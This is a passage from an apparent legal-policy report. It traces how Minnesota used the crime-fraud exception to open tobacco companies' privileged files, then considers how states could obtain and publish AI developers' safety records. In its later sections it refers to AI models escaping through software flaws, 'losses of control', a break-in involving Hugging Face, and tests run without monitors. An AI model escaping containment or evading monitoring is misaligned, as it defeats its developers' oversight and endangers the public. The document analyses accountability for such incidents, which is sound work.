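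The industry did something similar with its joint research body, the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1954 newspaper advertisements, it had promised that a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would lead the council. The council gave ordinary grants, but company lawyers also picked "special projects". According to a document from Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, a proposal that the council's scientific director liked became a council project, and one he disliked became a "lawyers' special project". The companies claimed that the results of the lawyers' projects were privileged, so they could publish the convenient findings and withhold the rest.

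Minnesota argued that most of this material had never been privileged, since copying a laboratory report to a lawyer doesn't make it legal advice. For the rest, the state invoked the crime-fraud exception. Under Minnesota law, it had to present only a prima facie case of crime or fraud, meaning enough evidence to support the accusation if nobody rebutted it, and show that the communications were closely related to the fraud.

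The state's lawyers had to make this case without reading the documents they wanted to open. They used unprivileged documents and the companies' privilege logs, which describe each document withheld. The logs gave little detail, and R.J. Reynolds had described more than 6,800 documents only with phrases such as "scientific research". But the lawyers could still count the entries. More than 19,000 of the company's entries, about 40% of the total, concerned scientific research on smoking and health, a surprisingly large amount for a legal department to hold.

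On May 9, 1997, Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had made its prima facie case. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The companies could still try to rebut the evidence before Mark Gehan, a lawyer Fitzpatrick had appointed as special master to review the privilege claims.

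The tobacco companies argued to Gehan that the state had to prove every element of fraud, including that someone had relied on a lie. Gehan disagreed, partly because the consumer-protection statutes in the state's complaint did not require proof of reliance. The claims Humphrey chose in 1994 therefore made it easier to open privileged files three years later. Gehan also counted a failure to research a product's safety, or to warn customers of bad results, as fraudulent conduct. That was the most debatable step in the case, because some courts require proof of ordinary fraud.

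Fitzpatrick estimated that reviewing 150,000 documents at five minutes each would take one lawyer 12,500 hours, or more than six years. So he had the companies sort them into fourteen categories by subject. Gehan read a random sample from each category, along with extra documents that either side picked, and then recommended whether the whole category should stay closed. The companies could argue to him without the state's lawyers in the room.

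The companies also saw in advance the list of documents Gehan would read, and then dropped their privilege claims on many of them. He kept those documents in the sample anyway. Otherwise the sample would have contained only the companies' best claims, and he would have judged the unread documents by those.

Liggett's files were the first to be opened. The company had settled in March 1997 and waived its own privilege, but the other tobacco companies objected to the release of about 2,400 of its documents, claiming a joint-defense privilege. Gehan held three days of hearings, where the companies called one witness, who testified about two documents. He recommended opening 834 of the documents, and Fitzpatrick agreed in December.

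Gehan reported on the other companies' documents on February 10, 1998, three weeks into the trial. He recommended opening four of the fourteen categories, about 39,000 documents. These four covered scientific research, the lawyers' special projects, the drafting of public statements, and documents that other courts had already opened or that Minnesota's lawyers had singled out. He left the other ten closed, so the companies kept more than 80% of the withheld documents secret.

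Bob Weber, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, told reporters that nobody should lose privilege over documents that no one had looked at. His objection was fair, because any sample misses things and some of the 39,000 documents were probably honest legal advice. But when the American companies later reviewed their 37,000 documents for another lawsuit, they still claimed privilege over only about 25,000, dropping the claim for nearly a third.

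The state's lawyers also worried that the companies had put documents in the wrong categories. They searched the logs for "nicotine" and "addiction" and found 458 documents that they said the companies had misfiled under subjects Gehan was leaving closed. He checked a sample and could not dismiss the pattern as chance. Fitzpatrick opened all 458 a week before the case settled.

### The appeals and Congress

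Fitzpatrick adopted Gehan's report on March 7, 1998. The companies lost in Minnesota's court of appeals on March 17, in its supreme court on March 27, and in the US Supreme Court on April 6. They handed over the documents soon afterward, while presenting their defense to the jury. McCallum (1998), in *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, reported that a newcomer to the courtroom might have thought the state was still putting on its own case.

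The appeals courts endorsed review by category less firmly than the result suggests. The court of appeals held that the companies had challenged it too late, on the eve of trial. The state's supreme court called reading every document "an impossibility", but said it was not deciding whether Fitzpatrick's procedure was proper. In 2000 the court of appeals upheld the procedure, partly because the companies had abused the privilege. A company that makes careful privilege claims could fairly argue that the precedent doesn't apply to it.

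Law professors Imwinkelried and McCall, in their paper *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc.*, accept the case's message about legal ethics but argue that it neglects the public interest in product safety research. That research is worth protecting, but in the Minnesota case secrecy had mostly served to hide its results.

Congress made the release irreversible when the House Commerce Committee, chaired by Thomas Bliley, a Republican from Virginia, subpoenaed the opened documents and put nearly all of them on the internet. A state judge's protective order did not bind the committee, which held back only 39 of the American companies' 37,000 documents. The companies later asked the court of appeals to keep the documents confidential, but the court held that the question was moot because it could not make published documents secret again.

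Bliley's committee did not subpoena the roughly 2,000 British documents, so their release depended on the state court. Fitzpatrick lifted his protective orders in November 1998, and the companies appealed. Toussaint explained that a court may lift such an order after weighing factors such as whether a company relied on it and whether the public needs the information. The companies could hardly say that a promise of secrecy had persuaded them to cooperate, since they had produced the records only after repeated court fights. The court upheld the release in 2000.

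### What the files proved

The table sets three of the industry's public statements beside internal documents from the same year.

| Year | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | The Tobacco Institute, a trade group, claims a "special responsibility to help science determine the facts" | Alan Rodgman, an R.J. Reynolds scientist, writes that the evidence against cigarette smoke "is overwhelming" |
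| 1970 | The Council for Tobacco Research cites "deficiencies of the tobacco causation hypothesis" | A senior Philip Morris scientist tells the company's president that the industry wants evidence "which we believe denies the allegations" |
| 1972 | A Tobacco Institute advertisement says the matter "is still a question" | A Tobacco Institute memo describes "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" |

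The 1962 pair is striking because Rodgman wrote two years before the surgeon general declared that smoking causes lung cancer. But Rodgman was one scientist, and the press release came from a trade group, so a defense lawyer could say that its author had never seen his work. The 1972 pair avoids this problem because both documents came from the same organization. It is the best proof of intent in the table, but Cipollone's lawyers had found the 1972 memo years before the Minnesota case.

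More importantly, the Minnesota case showed that the whole industry had known of the danger, so no company could still claim that Brown & Williamson's leaked files were unusual. In 1958, three British scientists visited American tobacco companies and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

The privileged documents also showed how R.J. Reynolds concealed research. The company's log listed Rodgman's 1955 report, "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", as work by a company scientist to help lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue", and the report stayed secret for 43 years. An internal history by the company's outside lawyers recorded that the scientist Claude Teague had surveyed the cancer research in 1953. Teague believed that the company's general counsel had wanted every copy of the survey collected and destroyed. Another researcher, who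 was studying cancer-causing chemicals in smoke, was told to keep his results in laboratory notebooks and not write a final report.

Some documents proved less than they seemed to. In one memo, a Reynolds research manager named Senkus offered to remove reports from the files if the company's defense in lawsuits required it. He also wrote that the company invalidated about fifteen reports a year for reasons such as errors in interpreting data. The memo shows that he was willing to destroy evidence, but the Minnesota Daily noted that no testimony or document in court that day suggested anyone had actually removed the reports.

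### The two settlements

The companies settled with Minnesota on May 8, 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. They agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million over five. The consent judgment barred the companies from making material misrepresentations and from targeting children, and required them to close one of their trade groups.

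The companies had been placing their documents in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one, for the British firms, in Guildford, England. The settlement also gave the public access to both for ten years, according to *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*, an article about cigarette smuggling that draws on the Guildford files. Anyone who wanted to read the documents had to travel to the depositories.

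In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest cigarette companies. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to post their documents on public websites, which they had to keep updating until 2010. Japan Tobacco did not join the agreement, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* lists the company's lack of transparency among its advantages over competitors.

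After both settlements, companies kept back documents they still considered privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of* studies how the industry tried to shape a scientific report on less harmful tobacco products, and notes that the companies were still withholding drafts of what they had told the report's authors.

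### From the depositories to a public archive

UCSF's library, which had published the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, opened a permanent tobacco archive in 2002 and copied the companies' websites into it, so the records would survive if the depositories and websites closed. The Minnesota depository closed in 2021, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025).

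UCSF Library counts over 14 million items in its tobacco archive, though the count is undated. The wider library, which now also holds opioid, chemical, food and fossil-fuel records, has more than 26 million documents (Tasker, *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*). The tobacco collection is still growing because states keep suing. By early 2026 the library had posted 4.9 million documents that states had made the vaping company Juul release in settlements (Glantz, *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*).

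The US Justice Department used the records in the racketeering case it brought against the companies in 1999. The trial ran from September 2004 to June 2005. Before the trial, the department filed a 2,543-page summary of what it meant to prove, according to *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, an article by a scientist whom the filing criticized. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, citing their internal documents throughout. She could not make them give up their past profits, but she ordered them to keep disclosing documents.

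Researchers have used the files on subjects that Minnesota's lawyers never raised. The smuggling article describes how two scholars, Lee and Collin, compared British American Tobacco's internal sales figures for China with official import records. The company had sold far more cigarettes there than anyone had legally imported, and its staff called the difference "transit" trade. By the end of 2024, the library had counted 1,209 publications that cite its documents from all industries.

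These studies can still miss a lot. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* uses about 1,000 documents to trace the international groups through which companies coordinated their lobbying. It warns that its findings probably understate those groups' activities because the companies had a history of destroying records.

### How far the precedent goes

The other 49 states were paid without winning a court fight over documents like Minnesota's, and some of them had never sued. Mississippi, Florida and Texas settled with the industry in 1997 and early 1998 without a full trial, and 46 states then signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Judges in Florida, Texas and Washington had also found evidence of crime or fraud, but Ciresi and colleagues say that courts outside Minnesota ordered companies to give plaintiffs only a handful of privileged documents.

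Minnesota got more money than the states that signed the national agreement, roughly $1,300 per resident over 25 years compared with about $900. The documents may account for some of the gap, but so may the fact that the jury was about to deliberate. A state that mainly wants money can get most of it by settling early. But every state, researcher and later plaintiff can use the records for free, so each attorney general has a reason to let another one litigate to get them.

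Humphrey could have stopped in June 1997, when the industry and a group of attorneys general proposed a national settlement, but he rejected it. By then Minnesota had the indexes and a crime-fraud ruling from the month before, but it did not get the 39,000 documents for another ten months.

| Event | Date | Months after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| First order to hand over indexes | March 1995 | 7 |
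| State receives the indexes | June 1996 | 22 |
| Prima facie finding of crime or fraud | May 1997 | 33 |
| Trial begins | January 1998 | 41 |
| State receives the 39,000 documents | April 1998 | 44 |
| Settlement | May 1998 | 45 |
| Judge lifts the protective orders | November 1998 | 51 |
| Appeals court upholds the release | 2000 | More than 60 |

Several things had to go right for Minnesota to obtain the companies' files and make them public. The state had a law firm that could afford to wait, a judge who kept to his trial date, and leaked papers from which it learned what to look for. The companies had already indexed their files, and they claimed privilege so carelessly that they lost the court's trust. One defendant broke with the others, and a congressional committee published the documents the court had opened.

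### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

The biggest difference between the tobacco case and a suit against an AI developer is the money at stake. Minnesota had $1.77 billion in medical bills to recover, and a share of that was enough to keep a private firm on the case for four years. California's penalties against OpenAI could be as low as $400,000. No firm would finance years of litigation for a share of that, so the state would have to pay for it. States suing over harm to teenagers may have larger claims, but a teenager's distress is much harder to trace to a chatbot than lung cancer is to cigarettes.

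AI developers' files also cover a much shorter period. Minnesota could compare forty years of private research with forty years of denials, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Long-running concealment will be harder to prove, but the people who wrote the documents will usually be available to testify. There may be at least as many pages, since the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in alone could fill more than a tenth as many as Minnesota received. AI records are easier to lose. Teague's survey survived advice to destroy it because someone had kept a paper copy, but automatic deletion leaves no such copy.

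When Minnesota sued, the science on smoking's harm was settled and the surgeon general had been saying for thirty years that it caused cancer, so the state only needed the files to show that the companies knew. Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and an alarming result in a developer's files might be wrong. A state can avoid that argument by suing over a narrow statement, such as a company's public claim that it monitored its tests. A court can decide whether that claim was true without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

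AI developers also deny the risks of their products less than cigarette companies did. Cigarette companies insisted for decades that the danger was unproven, and Minnesota built its crime-fraud case on those denials. OpenAI and its rivals publish warnings about their own models, and Florida quotes some of them in its complaint. To find crime-fraud, a judge would probably want evidence of a specific deception, such as a safety report that a developer's lawyers helped write to avoid disclosing a failed test. A memo that a company's lawyers commission after an incident also raises harder privilege questions than Colby's research reports did.

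There are about as many leading AI developers in the United States as there were big cigarette companies, so a few lawsuits could cover most of the industry. However, Liggett could turn against the other cigarette companies because the state had sued them together, while California has sued only OpenAI and its nonprofit parent. Cigarette makers also ran joint research bodies and shared lawyers, which let Minnesota use one company's files against the rest. AI developers seem to share much less. In an AI case, an employee is more likely to defect than a company, and several safety researchers have already left the leading companies with public complaints. Foreign developers may escape altogether, as Japan Tobacco did.

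Other conditions carry over better to AI developers, who already keep their records in searchable databases. Fitzpatrick's distinction between facts and lawyers' opinions also suits these databases well. A state could request a list of every test run, with its date, model, staff and outcome code but without any notes that lawyers had added. A developer might object that the list would expose trade secrets, an argument the cigarette companies did not seriously make about their indexes.

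Bliley's congressional committee put the cigarette companies' documents online seven months before the Minnesota court lifted its protective orders. Congress can still do this, since any committee chair with subpoena power could demand the same records as a state.

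## Handling claims of privilege, trade secrecy and security risk over AI safety records

Even after the Minnesota court found evidence of fraud, the cigarette companies kept secret more than 80% of the documents they had withheld as privileged. An AI developer can claim privilege too. It can also argue that its records contain trade secrets and that some of them would help a hacker or a weapon-maker, arguments that hardly mattered in the tobacco case.

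A valid privilege claim keeps a record from everyone, including the state's lawyers. Trade secrecy and security are mainly reasons to keep a record from rivals, attackers and the public, so a judge can often let the state read it under restrictions. A state should therefore make the developer specify which ground it is claiming for each document, because a "confidential" stamp could refer to any of the three.

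### When an incident investigation is privileged

After an incident, companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, hoping that attorney-client privilege or the work-product rule will protect the findings. The privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Courts have considered both claims in suits over stolen customer data.

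In 2015 Capital One hired Mandiant, a security firm, to help with any future breach. When the bank confirmed a breach in July 2019, it retained a law firm, and a new agreement put Mandiant under that firm's direction with the same tasks as before. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, and the report then went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

Customers suing Capital One asked for Mandiant's report, and in June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to produce it under a protective order. Nobody disputed that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, but Capital One also had to prove that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation. It couldn't, because it had already bought the same work. It had also paid part of the bill from its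 cybersecurity budget and only later relabeled the payments as legal expenses.

Capital One complained that the ruling would push companies to stop keeping investigators on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones in the middle of a crisis. The judge replied that a company could protect its lawyers' work by using a different vendor, a different scope of work or a separate team.

Clark Hill, a law firm that hackers had attacked, said its usual security contractor had handled the ordinary investigation while a second firm worked for its lawyers. In January 2021 a federal judge ordered Clark Hill to produce the second firm's report and related materials, according to *Potential Solutions for Maintaining Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protections* (Peretti, Knight and Poole, 2021). The judge found that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement" and wanted technical expertise, not legal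 advice (Clifford Chance, 2021). The gas station chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute that year, although it had hired a lawyer on the day of the first alerts and the lawyer had hired the investigator (Bracewell, 2021).

Companies sometimes succeed in keeping investigation records privileged. Target ran an ordinary investigation alongside a separate one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a judge read the disputed documents privately and protected most of those from the lawyers' investigation. Experian, a credit bureau, won in 2017, partly because its own incident team never got the full report. But *Privilege Under Pressure*, by the blogger Dissent (2025), passes on lawyers' advice that companies should assume privilege will not cover their communications with a forensic firm.

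### Applying the rule to AI records

Privilege doesn't cover facts, so a state can often learn what a lawyer's letter says about testing without seeing the letter. Suppose a lawyer writes to a developer's board, "No monitor ran on 212 of the tests, which is our biggest weakness if California sues." The state can't get the letter, but it can demand the monitoring logs and ask an engineer under oath how many tests ran without a monitor.

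A developer would probably have reviewed a model's escape even if no lawsuit were likely, because its engineers need to fix the flaw that allowed it. SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The state should get most of a single report written for both engineers and lawyers. If the developer runs separate investigations, the state will get the engineers' report but probably not the lawyers'.

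To find out whether the two investigations were really separate, the state can ask who hired the investigators, whether they were already under contract, who paid, and who received the report. The Alabama Attorney General's Office requires OpenAI's list of withheld documents to name everyone who helped prepare each one, which would reveal when a technical employee wrote a document listed under a lawyer's name.

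A routine safety evaluation is almost never privileged, because developers test each new model whether or not anyone is suing. But if parents sue over a chatbot's advice to their son, and the company's lawyers order a test of how often the model gives such advice, that test is probably work product.

A court can still order a company to produce the factual parts of work product if the other side has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. This exception could matter a lot in AI cases because outsiders can't repeat a test once the developer retires the model. If a developer wipes the machines its agents used, as OpenAI did with some in July, an investigator's copy of their contents may be the only one left.

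Privilege claims will be harder to challenge in California's own case. The state sued in San Francisco Superior Court, which doesn't have to follow the federal data-breach rulings. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), California's Supreme Court held that privilege covered a lawyer's entire opinion letter, including the facts in it, and that a judge could not make the company show the letter to determine whether it was privileged. That would make it hard to repeat Minnesota's method, in which a special master read samples. The state would have to base its argument on who commissioned a report and why, and get the facts from logs and witnesses.

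A developer can also lose privilege by disclosing protected material. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company that had given its lawyers' investigation report to federal authorities could not withhold it from investors who were suing, even though the authorities had signed confidentiality agreements. A developer that shares its lawyers' review with an outside evaluator may run the same risk.

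In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data from a pirate library, and OpenAI said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025). The good-faith defense in SB 53 could lead to similar disputes. If a developer cites its lawyers' approval of a sentence in a safety report as evidence of good faith, the state can ask to see what the lawyers wrote.

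### What counts as a trade secret

In most states, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI relied on the first half of that definition when it sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument is much weaker against a subpoena because the state's lawyers don't build models. The remaining risks are that the records leak or that experts who see them also advise the developer's rivals.

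California courts use a test from *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), in which people suing over a tire failure wanted the tire's rubber formulas. The company has to prove that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show specifically why it needs the information to prove its case. If it succeeds, the company has to explain why a protective order wouldn't be enough. The court refused to order disclosure because the plaintiffs had not shown that they needed the formulas.

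A state's request for a training method could also fail if the state doesn't need the method to prove its case. To prove that a developer lied about isolating its tests, for example, the state needs the test machines' network settings but not the method used to make the model better at hacking.

Evaluation scores are easier to get and publish than training methods. Learning that a model completed 41 of 100 simulated attacks doesn't show rivals how to beat that score, whereas learning a training method could save them months of work. Developers also publish favorable scores, so they will struggle to argue that a bad score on the same test is a trade secret.

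Test questions deserve more protection than scores. Published questions can end up in the training data for later models, which ruins the test. Whether to protect scores for an unreleased model is harder to decide, since they show rivals how far the developer has got, but they lose most of their value to rivals when the model goes on sale.

Developers also treat some records as confidential that probably wouldn't qualify as trade secrets, such as old drafts that would be of little use to a rival. In its review of OpenAI's methods for testing an open-weight model, METR (2025) mentioned differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR agreed and says the removal didn't change its conclusions.

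### Designing the protective order

A protective order for AI records needs several levels, because disclosing staff messages poses very different risks from disclosing training code. The table shows one possible design.

| Level | Typical records | Who may see them | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Staff messages, incident tickets, scores for released models | The state's lawyers, experts and witnesses | The state's own systems |
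| Highly confidential | Test questions, scores for unreleased models | The state's lawyers and named experts who don't work for rivals | Encrypted storage that logs who opens each file |
| Inspection only | Training methods, source code, working attack code | A few named experts | An offline computer at the developer's office or a neutral site |

The strictest level is common in software cases. The federal court in Northern California publishes a model order that lets experts read source code on a secured computer, in a secured room without internet access, and request limited printouts.

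On-site review leaves the state dependent on the company. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased search results stored on one of those machines. The engineers recovered most of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo much of their work. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspaper had requested. A state should ask for a neutral host, or at least for daily backups that the developer can't alter.

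A room where experts can only read would be useless for 1,300 transcripts, which nobody could finish in a lifetime. The order should let the experts bring search software. OpenAI has accepted something similar from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is starting a six-week review inside the company this month. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff can use some of their own tools there.

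Companies tend to mark too many records as confidential because they face no penalty for it. A protective order can discourage this by making a marking lapse unless the developer justifies it within fourteen days of the state challenging it. The order should also let the state share records with other attorneys general who accept the same terms.

### Records that would help an attacker

No general privilege lets a private company refuse a state's demand because a record is dangerous. The federal government can block evidence that would expose state secrets, but a developer can't invoke that power. Information about nuclear weapons may be an exception, because federal law restricts design information even if a private person works it out. A developer that tested a model's nuclear knowledge might therefore break the law by sending the model's answers to a state lawyer. Courts have rarely ruled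 on how far that restriction extends.

For anything else, the developer has to ask the judge for a protective order and show that disclosure would probably cause a specific harm. Developers can sometimes show this. A transcript of a successful attack may contain a working method for exploiting an unfixed flaw, and a biology test may contain a model's step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Giving these records to the state carries some risk even if it never publishes them, because someone may try to steal them from a government office.

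These dangers rarely justify withholding a whole record. A judge can order the developer to black out the commands in a transcript but leave the times, the target and what the staff did. If the substance itself is dangerous, a summary such as "the model correctly answered nine of the twelve steps" can replace it. Federal judges already allow such substitutes for classified evidence in criminal trials.

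Delaying publication works well for software flaws because they become less dangerous once people install the fix. Google's Project Zero, which hunts for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days before publishing the details. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The company would therefore find it awkward to insist on permanent secrecy in court.

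### Telling a hazard from an embarrassment

A judge can't be expected to know whether a page of code is dangerous, but can appoint an expert to read the unredacted record and say what a competent attacker could do with the passage that they couldn't do without it. If the expert can't name anything, the developer is probably worried about its reputation.

The judge can also check whether the developer publishes the same kind of detail when the results are good, and whether the information is already public. Hugging Face has published a technical timeline of the July attack, and Alabama cites that timeline in its subpoena. To keep its own transcripts secret, OpenAI would have to show what dangerous details they contain that the timeline does not.

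Outside evaluators already review unredacted safety records for developers. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and its public review covers the redactions. For a separate review of Anthropic's work on the risks of automated research, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark where nonpublic evidence had shaped its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. A court could ask its expert for the same assurance about redacted records.

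These reviews depend on the developers' cooperation, while a court's expert could rely on a judge's order. A suitable expert may be hard to find, though, because few people understand both the models and the attacks, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The judge should require candidates to disclose such ties and make both sides share the expert's fee.

### Getting the records from someone else

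If OpenAI answers Alabama's question about the networks and accounts involved in the July break-in, the state will have a list of who to subpoena next. The subpoena also requires OpenAI to name whoever has the answer to any question it can't answer.

The victims' files are the easiest to get. OpenAI has no privilege over Hugging Face's server logs, which may also contain the exact times that are missing from OpenAI's transcripts. Organizations that received the messages OpenAI redacted for California should have complete copies. Business customers may have security notices and the developer's answers to their questions about testing, which would help prove what it told buyers. Some customers may be reluctant to upset a supplier, though.

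Evaluators' contracts stop them from publishing some of what they know. In November OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. OpenAI will get Transluce's report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information.

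Apollo's terms are better in one way, since OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Courts generally won't let a private confidentiality agreement block a state's valid subpoena. Most such agreements allow for this and require the recipient to warn the other party, so that it can ask a judge for protection. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organization. These levels would help a judge decide how to treat each file.

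A subpoena to an evaluator may still fail or yield little. OpenAI is providing the devices that Transluce's staff will use on site, so much of the raw evidence may never leave the company. Apollo is headquartered in London, where a state subpoena has no force. Its files may also contain little, because Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its access, potentially leaving it unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

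Courts can also protect researchers. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to make two business professors hand over their interviews with employees of Netscape, Microsoft's rival, partly because Microsoft could question the employees itself. A developer or an evaluator could make the same argument against a state that seeks the evaluator's records before pressing the developer for its own copy. The evaluator's copy is most valuable when the developer's is missing or has been altered.

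Sometimes the state can get an evaluator's work from the developer. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A state that demands the committee's papers could get the passages OpenAI kept from the public, along with proof that directors received them.

### Sorting five records

Suppose a state has sued the developer whose safety report said that "tests run in isolated, monitored environments". The developer objects to making five records public, and the judge has to decide how to handle each.

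| Record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's message saying "these numbers look awful, use the spring run instead" | Release | It is embarrassing, but it contains no legal advice, trade secret or help for an attacker |
| A table of hacking scores for a released model, with a column on how engineers trained each version | Release with redaction | The scores are evidence, while the training column would help rivals |
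| A report on an escape by the developer's regular security firm, with a letter in which outside lawyers assess likely lawsuits | Release the report and withhold the letter | The firm would have written the report anyway, but the letter is legal advice |
| A model's full answers in a test of biological-weapons knowledge | Withhold | The answers could help a weapon-maker, and the score can be public |
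| A transcript of a model escaping through an unfixed flaw in another company's software | Release with redaction | Only the method of attack is dangerous, and only until users install a fix |

The ruling on the security firm's report is the one most likely to change with the facts. If the lawyers had hired a new firm, given it different questions and kept the answers to themselves, the judge would probably withhold the report, leaving the state to rely on the engineers' account. The state's access also varies by record. Its expert could read the biology answers on an offline computer, but nobody working for the state could read the lawyers' letter.

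The judge should order the developer to tell the software's maker about the flaw immediately, and should set a date on which the transcript's redactions end unless the developer shows that the danger remains. The timestamps should be visible from the start, so that the public can judge how well the developer monitored its tests without learning how the model got out. For example, they might show that an alert went off at 2:14 a.m. and nobody opened it until 9:30.

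## Moving records from sealed court files to the public

A judge can unseal only what someone has filed with the court, and most of the records a state collects are never filed. If California's lawyers obtained all 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack and attached five of them to a motion, a newspaper could ask the judge to release those five. The others would stay with the lawyers, probably under a protective order.

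### When the public has a right to see a record

In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious leader sued two newspapers for defamation. The trial judge made him disclose his group's donors but barred the newspapers from publishing what they learned. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because discovery exists to help the parties prepare for trial, and the public had never had a right to watch it. The newspapers could still print the same facts if they got them elsewhere. Under current federal rules, the parties send most discovery records only to each other and don't file them until they use them in the case.

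The public has a general right to inspect and copy records filed in court, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), though judges may restrict it. The strength of that right depends on why the record was filed. In federal courts in California, a company that wants to seal a record attached to a motion about the merits of the case must show "compelling reasons". For a record attached to a discovery dispute, it needs only "good cause", which is much easier to show. Trade secrets can meet the higher standard, but embarrassment and the risk of more lawsuits can't.

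California sued OpenAI in state court, where a judge can seal a record only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs public access, that openness would probably harm that interest, and that no narrower restriction would protect it. This rule doesn't apply to discovery motions, so the public would have a weak claim to incident files that the state attached to a motion to make OpenAI describe its 80 losses of control. The same files would be presumed public if the state attached them to a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide claims without a trial. A state that wants to expose records therefore has a reason to use them in arguing the merits, though a judge may lose patience with a motion full of irrelevant exhibits.

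In California, when the state files a record a company has marked confidential, the company normally has ten days to ask the judge to seal it. If it doesn't, the clerk moves the record to the public file. Outsiders can also join a case just to ask for unsealing, as the health-news site STAT did with the opioid maker Purdue's records in Kentucky. They can do so even after the parties settle. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), a federal appeals court let public-interest groups seek records from a case that had ended in a secret settlement.

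### Complaints with the redactions removed

A complaint is usually the fastest way to make a company's records public, because a state that has already investigated can quote them on the day it sues. On October 24, 2023, a coalition of states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in federal court in California, alleging that it had designed the platforms to hook teenagers and misled the public about the harm. The states had blacked out much of the complaint, but a mostly unredacted version became public about a month later. It alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts.

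New Mexico sued Meta separately that December, and a less redacted version of its complaint came out about six weeks later. It cited an internal presentation from 2021 estimating that 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment on Meta's platforms. Meta responded to both complaints by saying the states were using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

Removing redactions from a complaint exposes a company's records only if the company has handed over something worth quoting. California had so few of OpenAI's records when it sued that removing every redaction from its complaint would probably reveal little. The redacted passages in Kentucky's complaint against Character Technologies, by contrast, describe what users reported to the company. A newspaper could ask the judge to release them, as long as the children involved stayed anonymous.

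### Kentucky's failed redactions

In October 2024, 13 states and the District of Columbia filed separate suits against TikTok after an investigation lasting two and a half years. They had signed confidentiality agreements with the company, so each complaint had blacked-out passages. In Kentucky's complaint, the text was still there under the black boxes. Kentucky Public Radio read about 30 pages of secret material by copying the passages and pasting them into another document, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). NPR and the Kentucky station published their findings within days of the filing.

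One passage described an internal investigation that TikTok opened after a *Forbes* article, which found that a "high" number of underage users were stripping on live streams in exchange for virtual gifts (Michigan Public, 2024). In another, which Texas Public Radio (2024) broadcast, an executive urged colleagues to consider what the app might displace in young people's lives: "I literally mean sleep and eating and moving around the room."

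Kentucky's attorney general then persuaded the court to seal the entire complaint, making the official file more secret than it had been before the mistake. TikTok condemned NPR for reporting on sealed material, but NPR's reporter said the complaint was public when he obtained it. The law mostly supports NPR. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper did not have to pay damages for printing a rape victim's name that a sheriff's department had accidentally left in a report it gave to the press.

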